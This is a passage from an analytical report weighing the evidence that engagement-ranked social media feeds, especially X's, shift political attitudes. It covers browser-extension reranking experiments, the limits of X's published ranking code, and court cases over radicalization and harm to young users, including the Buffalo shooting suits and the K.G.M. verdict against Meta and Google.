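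Suppose the accounts that the algorithm leads someone to follow shift their opinions by 4 points, and the order of posts in their feed adds 1 point. Switching the algorithm on eventually produces a 5-point change, but switching it off removes only 1 point because they still follow those accounts. A trial that removes the algorithm from existing users can therefore find almost no effect even though the algorithm had previously changed their opinions.

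Participants in Meta's 2020 trials had generally used a ranked feed beforehand, so ranking could have affected them earlier despite the trials' null results. But the trials don't show that it did, and Facebook and X differ in their users, their content and how much politics they show.

The researchers inferred that the effects persist after people return to a chronological feed from the accounts people followed and from the lack of change among long-term users of the algorithmic feed. They didn't switch people to the algorithmic feed, switch them back and survey them again, so Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) overstates the result when it says the study showed persistence. The evidence on follows is also limited, because only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see which accounts they followed.

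### How reliable is the positive result?

The positive result comes from 1,206 people, about a quarter of the sample. A 5.5-point difference in the group that switched the algorithm on amounts to about 32 people. The 95% confidence interval is 0.8 to 10.2 points for that effect and 0.7 to 8.7 for policy priorities, so the true effects could be very small. The combined index, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations, is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on individual questions that happened to show a difference.

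A lack of data is unlikely to explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, since that comparison included three times as many people as the one for switching it on. The more serious problem is that the people who began on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were older and more educated on average, and more of them used X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two samples to match on these characteristics and got similar results, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra gives personality and stronger political predispositions as examples. People who dislike algorithmic feeds might also react to them differently.

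The answers in the table fit the persistence explanation quite well. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave similar answers to those who had been using it all along. But the two groups had originally chosen different feeds, so some of the similarity could be a coincidence.

Twitter's old holdback group could have provided a better test. Twitter randomly assigned new accounts to a ranked or chronological feed when people created them, so nobody in the comparison had chosen the chronological one. Surveying both groups would have shown the combined effect of years of ranking on people's opinions, but Huszár and colleagues measured only which tweets people saw.

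Other experts questioned how far the findings apply beyond the experiment. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist, told Science Media Centre Spain that X changes its algorithm constantly and that the results might be different today. The apparent effects were also concentrated among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

### Engagement or politics?

Even if the algorithm moved people's opinions, the engagement objective might not be responsible. Like the other trials of chronological feeds, this one tested the algorithmic feed as a whole, which on X also included posts from strangers and any boosts the company had chosen.

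Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, argued in Science Media Centre Spain that the rightward shift was probably a by-product of engagement ranking. In his view, the algorithm promotes whatever attracts attention, which in the US in 2023 happened to be more conservative content. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. This difference is weaker evidence for his explanation than it seems, because posts collect more likes when the algorithm shows them to more people.

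Arguments between users might also explain the shift. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, describes research finding that X's feed favours posts that clash with users' values, especially for people on the left. The researchers suggest that this happens because people reply to posts they dislike. According to Bekavac and Mayer, documentation released in 2023 listed the weight of a reply as 27 times that of a like, rising to 150 times if the post's author engaged with the reply. At those weights, a 2% chance of an ordinary reply adds more to a post's score than a 50% chance of a like.

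This could push conservative posts into Democrats' feeds without anyone at the company intending it. But Gauthier and colleagues found that the conservative share of political posts was higher in the algorithmic feed both for Democrats (9.3% rather than 5.4%) and for Republicans and independents (54.2% rather than 52.4%). If both sides argued equally with posts they dislike, Republicans should see more liberal posts too. Either people on the left argue more with such posts, or something else contributes to the tilt.

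A trial that changed only the engagement weights would help to settle whether they cause the political tilt in amplification. If the tilt remained, researchers would have to look at the supply of posts or special treatment for particular accounts.

### Did the new owner change the feed?

Many critics suspect that Musk deliberately changed the feed to favour his own politics. X's boost for paying users shows that the company was willing to favour some accounts for reasons other than predicted engagement. *A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation* (2024) also mentions a "power user multiplier" applied to Musk's own posts, but only in passing, and boosting one account is different from boosting a political side.

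The right-wing advantage also predates Musk's purchase of Twitter, so the purchase can't be its original cause, although he may have increased it. Huszár and colleagues measured the advantage in 2020, more than two years before the sale. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, by Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, found a similar pattern in feeds collected in February 2023, a few months after the sale. The 2023 experiment took place about a year before Musk publicly endorsed Trump.

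In November 2024, just after the presidential election, Morosini and colleagues found that X's algorithmic feed amplified right-leaning and toxic posts but did not significantly amplify left-leaning ones. For their right-leaning automated accounts, the feed reduced left-leaning content. These studies do not establish that the bias grew after the sale, because they used different kinds of accounts and different measures. A fair before-and-after comparison would have to follow the same politicians and use the same baseline. Even then, a sudden change could come from users joining or leaving X, since that would alter which posts attract engagement.

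### What the published code leaves out

X's published ranking code reveals the general structure of its ranking system, but it may not settle these questions. The code shows that X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, predicts how the user will respond to each, filters them and mixes the remaining posts with advertisements. When X first released the code in March 2023, it made the broader claim that outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) likewise describes the release as having made the ranking system publicly auditable.

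Bekavac and Mayer tried to audit X's released recommender code, as updated in 2025, by starting from the finished feed and tracing each decision back to its source. The code contains about 615,000 lines. They found 13 places where the working system depends on material X had not released, including trained models, outside services, lists of labels and production settings.

Outsiders can learn more about some parts of the system than others. The formula for an account's reputation score is fully visible. The published code multiplies the score of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, but X can override that number without changing the code. A table of "evergreen" content appears in the code only by name. Bekavac and Mayer found that the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

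The 2025 update made this problem worse by giving Grok, X's language model, a role in moderation, labelling and ranking. The code shows where the system uses Grok's labels, but not the instructions or model that produce them. The release also contains material from 2023 that the newer system no longer uses, including 36 references to settings. A reader who only searched the files could mistake this material for part of the current algorithm.

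Without the trained models and the data they use, researchers can't rerun the ranking with a different objective. Searching the code can't rule out political favouritism either, because a boost could sit in an unpublished setting or list. Researchers also can't confirm that X runs the code it published. Bekavac and Mayer examined the 2023 and 2025 releases, so researchers would have to check whether any later release includes the missing weights, models and data.

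## Experiments that re-rank feeds without the company's help

Since outsiders can't rerun X's ranking from its published code, some researchers reorder posts in the user's browser. This lets them show people their own feeds ranked in ways that no company offers, then survey them afterwards.

### How the method works

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on X. *Science* published it the following year as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The experiment had four steps.

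1. The participant installs an extension for the Chrome or Edge browser. When the participant opens the "For you" feed, X's server sends a batch of 35 posts, five of them advertisements. The extension intercepts the batch before it reaches the screen and passes it to the researchers' server.
2. A small, fast classifier picks out the political posts. A larger language model, GPT-3.5, checks each of these for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post that expresses at least four of the eight counts as hostile.
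3. The server changes the order. To reduce hostility, it moves each hostile post down by its position times its score times ten, so a post in third place that expresses five of the attitudes drops 150 places.
4. Participants rate their feelings towards the other party in surveys before and after the experiment, and on sliders that occasionally appear in the feed as yellow posts.

The control group's posts also go to the server but come back in their original order, so both groups wait equally long for the feed to load. Participants knew that the researchers would alter their feeds but not in which direction, according to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. In the final survey, 74% said they had noticed no effect, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern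 University that, because of concerns about censorship, the team chose not to remove any posts.

An extension can rearrange only what the platform sends. It has no access to the company's full stock of posts, predictions or weights. To show some people more hostility in their feeds, Piccardi and colleagues had to insert posts that X had recommended to other participants from the same party within the previous 24 hours.

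### Engagement against stated preferences

A 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus* by Smitha Milli and colleagues is the closest outside test of the engagement objective itself, although its extension only collected tweets. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users. The extension recorded the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, while an overlay hid the page. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order, judging how angry or partisan each one was, how it made them feel about each party, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

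The tweets chosen for engagement were more partisan than the chronological ones and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They also sounded angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Readers felt worse about the other party after reading them (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

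Users rated the political tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed, although they slightly preferred the engagement ranking's tweets overall. This is not what we would expect if the ranking were simply giving people the politics they wanted. Twitter's internal tests had shown that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted. One reason may be that people often reply to posts they dislike, but this explanation still needs a causal test, according to *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*.

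Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want more, then filled the feed with the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed.

However, the new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own party, but about as much as before towards the other party. The researchers found no significant difference between the engagement and stated-preference feeds in how readers felt about either party. Asking people what they want may therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without increasing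 the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

Nobody scrolled through the stated-preference feed, which drew on about 20 tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement. A platform could choose from a far larger pool, perhaps including civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to read. It would also have to predict people's preferences, whereas the researchers used their actual answers. Some of the improvement in mood was close to automatic, since people who want to see a tweet will usually say it made them feel better. The study is good evidence that a different objective would have changed what people saw on Twitter in early 2023, but it didn't follow their attitudes over time.

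### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi and colleagues measured attitudes but did not change what X's ranking algorithm optimizes. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed their ten-day study. Everyone had an ordinary feed for the first three days. For the next seven, some participants saw fewer hostile posts, and others saw more in a parallel experiment with its own control group.

Participants rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees, so either effect could be close to zero. The two results are more convincing together than either would be alone, because feelings warmed when hostile posts were reduced and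 cooled when they were increased.

This result may not contradict Meta's 2020 trials, which found no significant effect on affective polarization. Those trials changed the feed in broad ways that affected good and bad content together, and the one on like-minded sources removed only about one uncivil post a day. In the experiment on X, hostile posts made up 10.6% of what people saw, or roughly 17 posts a day, and reranking cut that by 91%. The researchers had also excluded people whose feeds contained little politics. A larger change in hostile content, among people who saw more of it, could plausibly produce an effect that Meta's trials missed.

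Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in one experiment and rose by 23% in the other, yet participants' feelings changed by about the same amount in both. Perhaps the inserted posts had more influence because the researchers drew them from the 100 most hostile available. Or the similarity may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals are wide.

The researchers compare their effects to three or more years of rising polarization in the United States. This conveys the size of a degree or two, but it makes the change sound more lasting than the evidence supports, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. Reranking also changed how angry and sad people said they felt while scrolling, by about four or five points out of 100, but there was no significant difference in emotions by the final survey.

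### Five rankings over six months

Stray and colleagues ran a much longer experiment, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They tested five rankings, three chosen through a competition among researchers and two of their own. Their extension could insert and delete posts as well as reorder them. They assigned each of the 9,386 participants to one of these rankings or to a control group that saw the platforms' usual order.

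| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 |
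| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Only Add News and the ranking that demoted toxic posts had statistically significant effects individually. When the researchers pooled all five rankings, as planned, they found a significant fall of 0.027 standard deviations in an index that combines thermometer ratings with questions about having friends in each party.

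The study's better-known figure, a 1.5-degree narrowing of the gap between people's ratings of the two parties, falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for significance. People's ratings of their own party seem to have fallen about as much as their ratings of the other party rose. The average gap was around 40 degrees, so even if the estimate is right, six months of alternative rankings narrowed it by less than 4%.

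The pooled effect is probably real, though certainly small. Chance alone would produce a fall this large roughly 2% of the time, but the researchers had preregistered ten main outcomes, and a strict correction for ten tests would require 0.5%. However, all five estimates point the same way, reducing polarization was the main purpose of most of the rankings, and Piccardi and colleagues had found something similar.

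The evidence is also weaker for Facebook and Reddit than the three-platform design suggests. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X before the rankings changed, the estimate fell to 0.015 and was no longer significant. That could be because the effect came mostly from X, or because the sample was only about half as large.

General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers detected no effect on wellbeing, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

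Participants also reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms. Researchers asked them whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they considered bad for the world. An index of their answers worsened by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts that participants didn't follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts that some of them may have valued. A company that judged Add News only by user satisfaction might well have dropped it, even though it reduced polarization as much as any other ranking.

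### Does hostility raise engagement?

Ranking for engagement favors hostile posts only if those posts produce engagement. An earlier field experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* (2022), tested whether they do. Stray and colleagues cite it as causal evidence that toxic content draws more engagement, whereas most earlier work had found only a correlation.

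The results of the reranking experiments are less consistent. In the 2024 version of their study, Piccardi and colleagues reported that people engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with milder ones. Seeing fewer hostile posts did not significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. They liked 4.15% of posts, against 4.96% in the control group, but this difference could have been due to chance. According to The Decoder, the *Science* version found slightly less time on the platform and fewer likes. Showing fewer hostile posts may therefore modestly reduce engagement, and the earlier null result shouldn't count as proof that it has no effect.

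In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes (roughly 7%) on Facebook and 0.20 minutes (roughly 11%) on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes (roughly 11%) on X. Such small changes are sizable percentages because participants spent little time on these sites on their computers. Stray and colleagues conclude that a ranking that is better for society need not be worse for business.

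The headline figures for time probably don't describe all five rankings. They nearly match the study's supplementary figures for the two bridging rankings pooled alone. The separate estimates for all five average to a gain in time on X of only about 0.13 minutes a day, and Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute.

Even so, the rise on X is a problem for the simplest version of the critics' argument. If X's ranking had been maximizing these people's time on the site, reordering their feeds should have reduced that time. Either the ranking maximized time poorly, or X was pursuing something else, such as replies or use on phones.

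In an experiment with a small news site, D'Ignazi and colleagues rewarded readers' highlights. They describe how an engagement objective could favour extreme articles even if those articles were no more engaging overall. Their model assumes that people prefer articles they agree with, people with extreme views highlight more often, and everyone clicks more on whatever is near the top.

Suppose 100 people visit the site. Eighty are moderates who click on a moderate article, and 5% of them highlight it. The other 20 have extreme views and click on an extreme article, and 20% of them highlight it. Each article gets four highlights. If only clicks count, the moderate article leads by 80 points to 20. If each highlight adds 100 points, the largest bonus in the model, the scores are 480 and 420. A few more highlights for the extreme article would put it on top, where moderates would start clicking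 on it too.

This mechanism fits Piccardi and colleagues' finding that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than mild ones. The evidence for the mechanism is stronger in simulation than in practice, because the experiment with human participants also gave left, centre and right readers separate rankings.

### Who took part

Recruiting people for these studies is hard. More than 255,000 people started the screening survey for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. About 17,100 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. Recruitment cost over $400,000. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, about 5,600 people began the screening task and 1,256 finished the experiment. Many dropped out at the start because they were using phones or unsupported browsers.

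Dropout on this scale would bias the comparison if the new rankings had driven particular people away. Both teams found that people left the treatment and control groups at similar rates, with no sign of a difference in the characteristics they had measured. The comparisons are therefore probably fair for the people who stayed, but those people are unusual. They were willing to let researchers record their feeds, and well over half in each study were Democrats. Piccardi and colleagues also excluded the 27% of screened users whose feeds were less than 5% political, so the average effect across all of X's users would probably be smaller.

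The restriction to desktop computers probably has the opposite effect. Stray and colleagues accepted anyone who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, so some participants did most of their scrolling on phones, where the extension couldn't rerank their feeds. The extension recorded an average of eight or nine minutes of use a day across the three platforms. Reranking everything participants saw might have changed their attitudes more, though nobody has tested that.

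### How much hostility comes from the objective?

In their *Science* study, Piccardi and colleagues compared X's feed with the same feed after they had pushed hostile posts out of sight. They could have got the same result if the hostile posts had been there only because participants followed hostile accounts. The experiment therefore doesn't show "that these algorithms cause polarization", although Scientific American presented it as compelling evidence for that claim.

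To blame the engagement objective, researchers would need to know how many hostile posts the same people would have seen under a different objective. Suppose ranking by stated preferences would have reduced hostile posts from 10.6% of the feed to 8%, a fall of about a quarter. Cutting hostile posts by 91% made people 2.11 degrees warmer, so if the effect is proportional to exposure, the engagement objective would make people about 0.6 degrees colder. But increasing hostile posts by 23% made people 2.48 degrees colder, so the effect of the objective might be about four times as large.

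The 8% is invented, because nobody has measured the real figure. Milli and colleagues came closest by comparing hostility under the two objectives, but they used a different definition of hostility and studied Twitter more than a year earlier. A better test would use an extension to give some people a live feed ranked by predicted engagement and others one ranked by predicted stated preferences. Both feeds would draw from the same large pool of posts, and researchers would survey everyone for several months.

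Even that experiment would leave out the people who write the posts. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than their experiment did, partly because politicians and journalists would adapt to a ranking that rewarded constructive posts. They may be right, but writers could learn to score well on the classifier without becoming more constructive. The team had to drop a score for "nuance" from its bridging rankings because the score mostly rewarded long comments.

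## Court cases over radicalization and harm to young users

Outside researchers can reorder a feed, but they can't make a company explain how it built one, as a court can. If a US lawsuit survives its early stages, the company has to hand over internal documents in discovery, and its executives may have to testify under oath. Judges dismissed the best-known suits over radicalization before discovery. Suits over harm to young users have gone further, and in March 2026 one ended in a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google.

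### Radicalization suits

Two prominent radicalization cases ended on a motion to dismiss, before either side presented evidence. At this stage, judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so a dismissal means that the law would give the plaintiffs no remedy even if the platform did everything they describe.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law against knowingly giving substantial help to terrorists. They argued in part that recommendation algorithms had shown the group's posts and videos to people likely to be interested in them. The US Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. The justices treated the algorithms as neutral infrastructure that matched all kinds of content with interested users, and found that the relatives' allegations did not show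 that the companies had knowingly assisted this attack. A recommender could help a terrorist group recruit without anyone at the company knowing or wanting it, but the court did not need to consider whether that had happened.

The Buffalo case was closer to the usual accusation against engagement ranking. In May 2022, a white teenager killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' families sued Meta, Google, Reddit and several other companies. They claimed that recommendation algorithms designed to maximize engagement had shown the shooter racist and violent content, and that addictive features had isolated him and kept him online.

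The companies relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The New York Appellate Division accepted this defence by three votes to two in *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). The majority held that deciding which posts to show someone is a publisher's job, whether an editor or an algorithm does it. They followed a federal ruling in a case over the murder of nine Black churchgoers in Charleston, in which the judges had compared Facebook's ranking to a newspaper editor's choice of front-page stories.

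Another federal appeals court had taken the opposite view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), after a child died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok had recommended. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't cover. The New York majority replied that if the recommendation were TikTok's own speech, the First Amendment would protect it.

The Supreme Court had not considered whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour. The New York majority said this didn't matter, because the families claimed that the companies had chosen material to maximize the shooter's engagement. That distinction is doubtful, because a ranking that maximizes predicted engagement relies heavily on users' past behaviour and so may be close to the kind of feed the Supreme Court had not considered.

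The majority also addressed causation, writing that the families could not plausibly claim the shooter would have murdered Black people if he had been addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. That is surely right, but critics of engagement ranking claim that it finds the content that holds a particular person's attention, which for some people is racist content. They don't claim that scrolling alone makes people violent. Under the majority's reading of Section 230, the families could not sue over the racist content, which they needed to explain the murders.

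### The November 2026 Buffalo ruling

New York's highest court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three on 23 November 2026 (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). For Meta, Google and Reddit, however, the majority used different reasoning, ruling on proximate cause instead of Section 230 (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). Proximate cause limits liability to reasonably foreseeable consequences, and the majority considered the massacre too extraordinary to be legally attributed to the companies' design choices.

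Proximate cause is a separate question from whether the recommendations had any effect. A court can accept that the shooter would never have become a racist without the recommendations and still decide that a company could not have foreseen a massacre. The ruling therefore leaves open whether the algorithms played a part, and the families never got to present evidence that they did.

Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, agreed with the dissenters that the families had properly claimed the platforms were addictive by design. But she found the link to the murders too weak, partly because the shooter had planned them so carefully. She also warned that liability would be very broad if a correlation between social media use and one user's harmful act were enough to establish it. The three dissenters would have let the case continue, citing the shooter's diary, in which he called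 himself an online "addict".

Attributing the shooting to recommendation algorithms would have been difficult at trial. The families themselves acknowledged that 4chan, Discord, Twitch and Snap, all of which the shooter used, had no content-recommendation algorithms. They would have had to separate what he absorbed on Facebook, YouTube or Reddit from what he absorbed elsewhere. His statement in court that he "believed what I read online" doesn't show where he read it.

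The majority limited its conclusion to cases like this one, in which the features allegedly harmed the shooter and the shooter harmed other people. Suits by young users who say the platforms harmed them directly can still go ahead in New York. The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) describes a compromise the institute had proposed to the court, under which Section 230 would continue to protect recommendation algorithms that merely amplify speech, but not design or engineering decisions that cause harm. A judge in Los Angeles had already made a similar distinction.

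### Separating design from content

The first social media addiction case to reach a US jury concerned a Californian known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley, who was 20 at trial. She said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), she testified that she compared herself constantly with others, ran to the school bathroom to check her likes, and developed depression and a distorted view of her body. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial began.

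The plaintiff's lawyers blamed infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and beauty filters. They focused on these features partly because Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the Los Angeles cases, had ruled that under Section 230 the companies could not be liable for harm caused by users' posts but could be liable for harm caused by the design of their platforms.

Meta argued that infinite scroll merely led K.G.M. to content, so any harm came from the content. Kuhl rejected this argument in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), reasoning that a feature that drives someone to keep watching can be a cause of harm even if the harm would not have occurred without the videos. The New York judges had treated the role of content as enough to defeat the Buffalo claims, whereas Kuhl treated it as one cause among several and left the jury to weigh them.

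Kuhl's jury instructions were stricter about recommendations. AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling* quotes an instruction that a company could not be liable for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. Jurors could hold the company liable for the endless feed but not for choosing which posts appeared in it, and choosing posts is the main thing a ranking objective does.

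The companies had also asked Kuhl to rule on individual parts of the case before the trial. Meta wanted decisions on 20 separate injuries, features and warnings, and Google wanted one on its curated feeds. Kuhl refused because California procedure doesn't allow a judge to decide an issue in advance unless the decision would dispose of a whole claim. This was a reasonable application of the rule, but it meant the features went to the jury together.

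### What the experts could tell the jury

The plaintiffs in the Los Angeles cases proposed eleven expert witnesses on whether social media can cause mental harm. Kuhl allowed ten to testify but barred those ten from discussing the companies' intentions, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025).

Kuhl's ruling on the experts in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025) distinguishes general from specific causation. The eleven experts addressed general causation, which is whether a product can cause a type of harm in some group of people. Specific causation is whether the product harmed a particular plaintiff, and establishing it requires knowledge of her life and of other possible causes.

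Kuhl asked only whether the expert's method was sound enough for a jury to hear, because a judge ruling on admissibility doesn't decide whether the expert is right. She relied on an earlier California case about a railway worker who had breathed diesel exhaust and died of lymphoma. The trial judge there had excluded an expert because no study showed that diesel exhaust caused that particular cancer. The appeal court reversed, holding that an expert may use judgement to infer a cause from an association.

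One of the admitted experts, Gary Goldfield, reviewed five years of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. He applied the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is likely to be causal, including how strong it is, whether the supposed cause comes first, and whether larger doses go with larger effects. The companies objected that Goldfield had grouped all platforms and all harms together. Kuhl replied that this was a criticism of his conclusions and that they could raise it in front of the jury.

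Goldfield lists personalized algorithms, likes, notifications and automatic scrolling among the harmful features, and he concludes that together they drive excessive use. He cites brain-imaging research in which young people who checked their accounts more often later responded more strongly to the prospect of likes. None of this evidence compares two versions of a feed that differ only in what they maximize, which is a serious weakness for anyone trying to attribute harm to the ranking.

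Kuhl also made a weak inference of her own. Many of the studies had found correlations between social media use and poor mental health regardless of what participants were viewing, which she took as a sign that the harm came from universal design features and not from content. But a study that doesn't distinguish between types of content can't show that content is irrelevant. If distressing videos harmed a tenth of viewers and the rest were fine, the study would still find an overall correlation. The correlations could also arise because unhappy teenagers use social media more.

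### Other possible causes

At the trial, Meta focused on K.G.M.'s life outside social media, pointing to medical records that suggested emotional and physical abuse at home. Both companies stressed that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems.

YouTube argued that it was more like television than a social network and that K.G.M. had used it less as she got older. PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that, by the company's figures, she averaged about one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, the part of the service with infinite scroll. This is a fair argument about Shorts, but Shorts launched in 2020, when K.G.M. was about 14, so the average excludes roughly her first eight years on YouTube. She also testified that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction.

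Kuhl has continued to let juries hear about alternative causes. In April 2026 she refused to exclude evidence of sexual assault and other such causes from the later cases, according to the Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026).

### The verdict and "substantial factor"

On 25 March 2026, ten of the twelve jurors found against both companies. They awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, or $4.2 million. The 70% is Meta's share of the damages, not an estimate of how much of K.G.M.'s distress came from Instagram.

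The jury answered yes to all seven questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta. In answering the first two, it found that Meta was negligent in "the design or operation of Instagram" and that this negligence was "a substantial factor" in harming K.G.M. The other five concerned whether Meta knew of a danger and should have warned users. No question mentions ranking, engagement or any individual feature, so a juror who blamed notifications and one who blamed beauty filters would have given the same answer.

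California's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. In an analysis published by Thomson Reuters (2026), lawyers call causation the central issue in the case and note that people easily overlook that negligence doesn't require a sole cause. Jurors who believed everything Meta's lawyers told them about K.G.M.'s home life could therefore still find against Meta.

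Researchers estimate the effect on a group, which doesn't show whether a particular person was harmed. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 teenagers would become depressed if they used platforms without the disputed features, and that the features raise the number to 120. A researcher would report an increase of two percentage points, with a margin of error, but couldn't tell from that result which of the 120 depressed teenagers were the extra 20. With no other information, the chance that any one of them was among the extra 20 would be one in six.

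The jury had other information, including K.G.M.'s testimony, her medical records and what her therapist had or hadn't written down. It had to give a yes-or-no answer about one person, based on what was more likely than not. It could also find that the features had made an existing depression worse, which would not show up in a count of new cases. The average effect across the population could therefore be small even if the effect on K.G.M. was large, and a verdict in her favour doesn't imply a large effect on anyone else.

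A scientific estimate of whether Instagram was a substantial factor also needs a baseline, which the verdict form doesn't specify. The baseline could be Instagram without infinite scroll, Instagram with a chronological feed, or no Instagram at all. The families in the Buffalo case listed some alternative designs, as the dissenting judges in the New York Appellate Division noted: ending the feed at some point, switching off automatic playback, stopping notifications at night, or making accounts easier to delete. A company could make all of these changes and still rank every post by predicted engagement.

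### Challenges to the verdict

Meta and Google asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or grant a new trial. She refused on 9 June 2026, again rejecting their argument that Section 230 shielded them, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). The Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that represents K.G.M. and worked on the Buffalo case, quotes her conclusion that the evidence was "sufficient to support a finding" that Instagram's features were a substantial factor. To reach that conclusion, she had to find only that reasonable jurors could have decided as they did, whether or not she agreed with them.

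ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July. Google said it would appeal too. In MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, a Meta spokesperson says the plaintiffs' theory improperly circumvents Section 230 and the First Amendment. If the appeal succeeds on those grounds, the verdict will be overturned for reasons unrelated to whether Instagram harmed K.G.M. Appeal courts also rarely reweigh evidence, so a ruling in her favour would add little to what is known about causation.

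The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection laws. That case concerned child predators and misleading statements about safety, so it provides even less evidence about ranking. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too.

### What discovery brought out

K.G.M.'s lawyers showed the jury internal documents about attracting children. One read: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram requires users to be at least 13. Mark Zuckerberg testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority, and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience.

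These documents are strong evidence of what Meta wanted and of what it knew about its users' ages. They are weaker evidence of harm, because children may return often to an app that is good for them, bad for them or neither. Zuckerberg's reply has a weakness too because, as the research on Twitter's engagement ranking suggested, continued use doesn't show that people are having a good experience.

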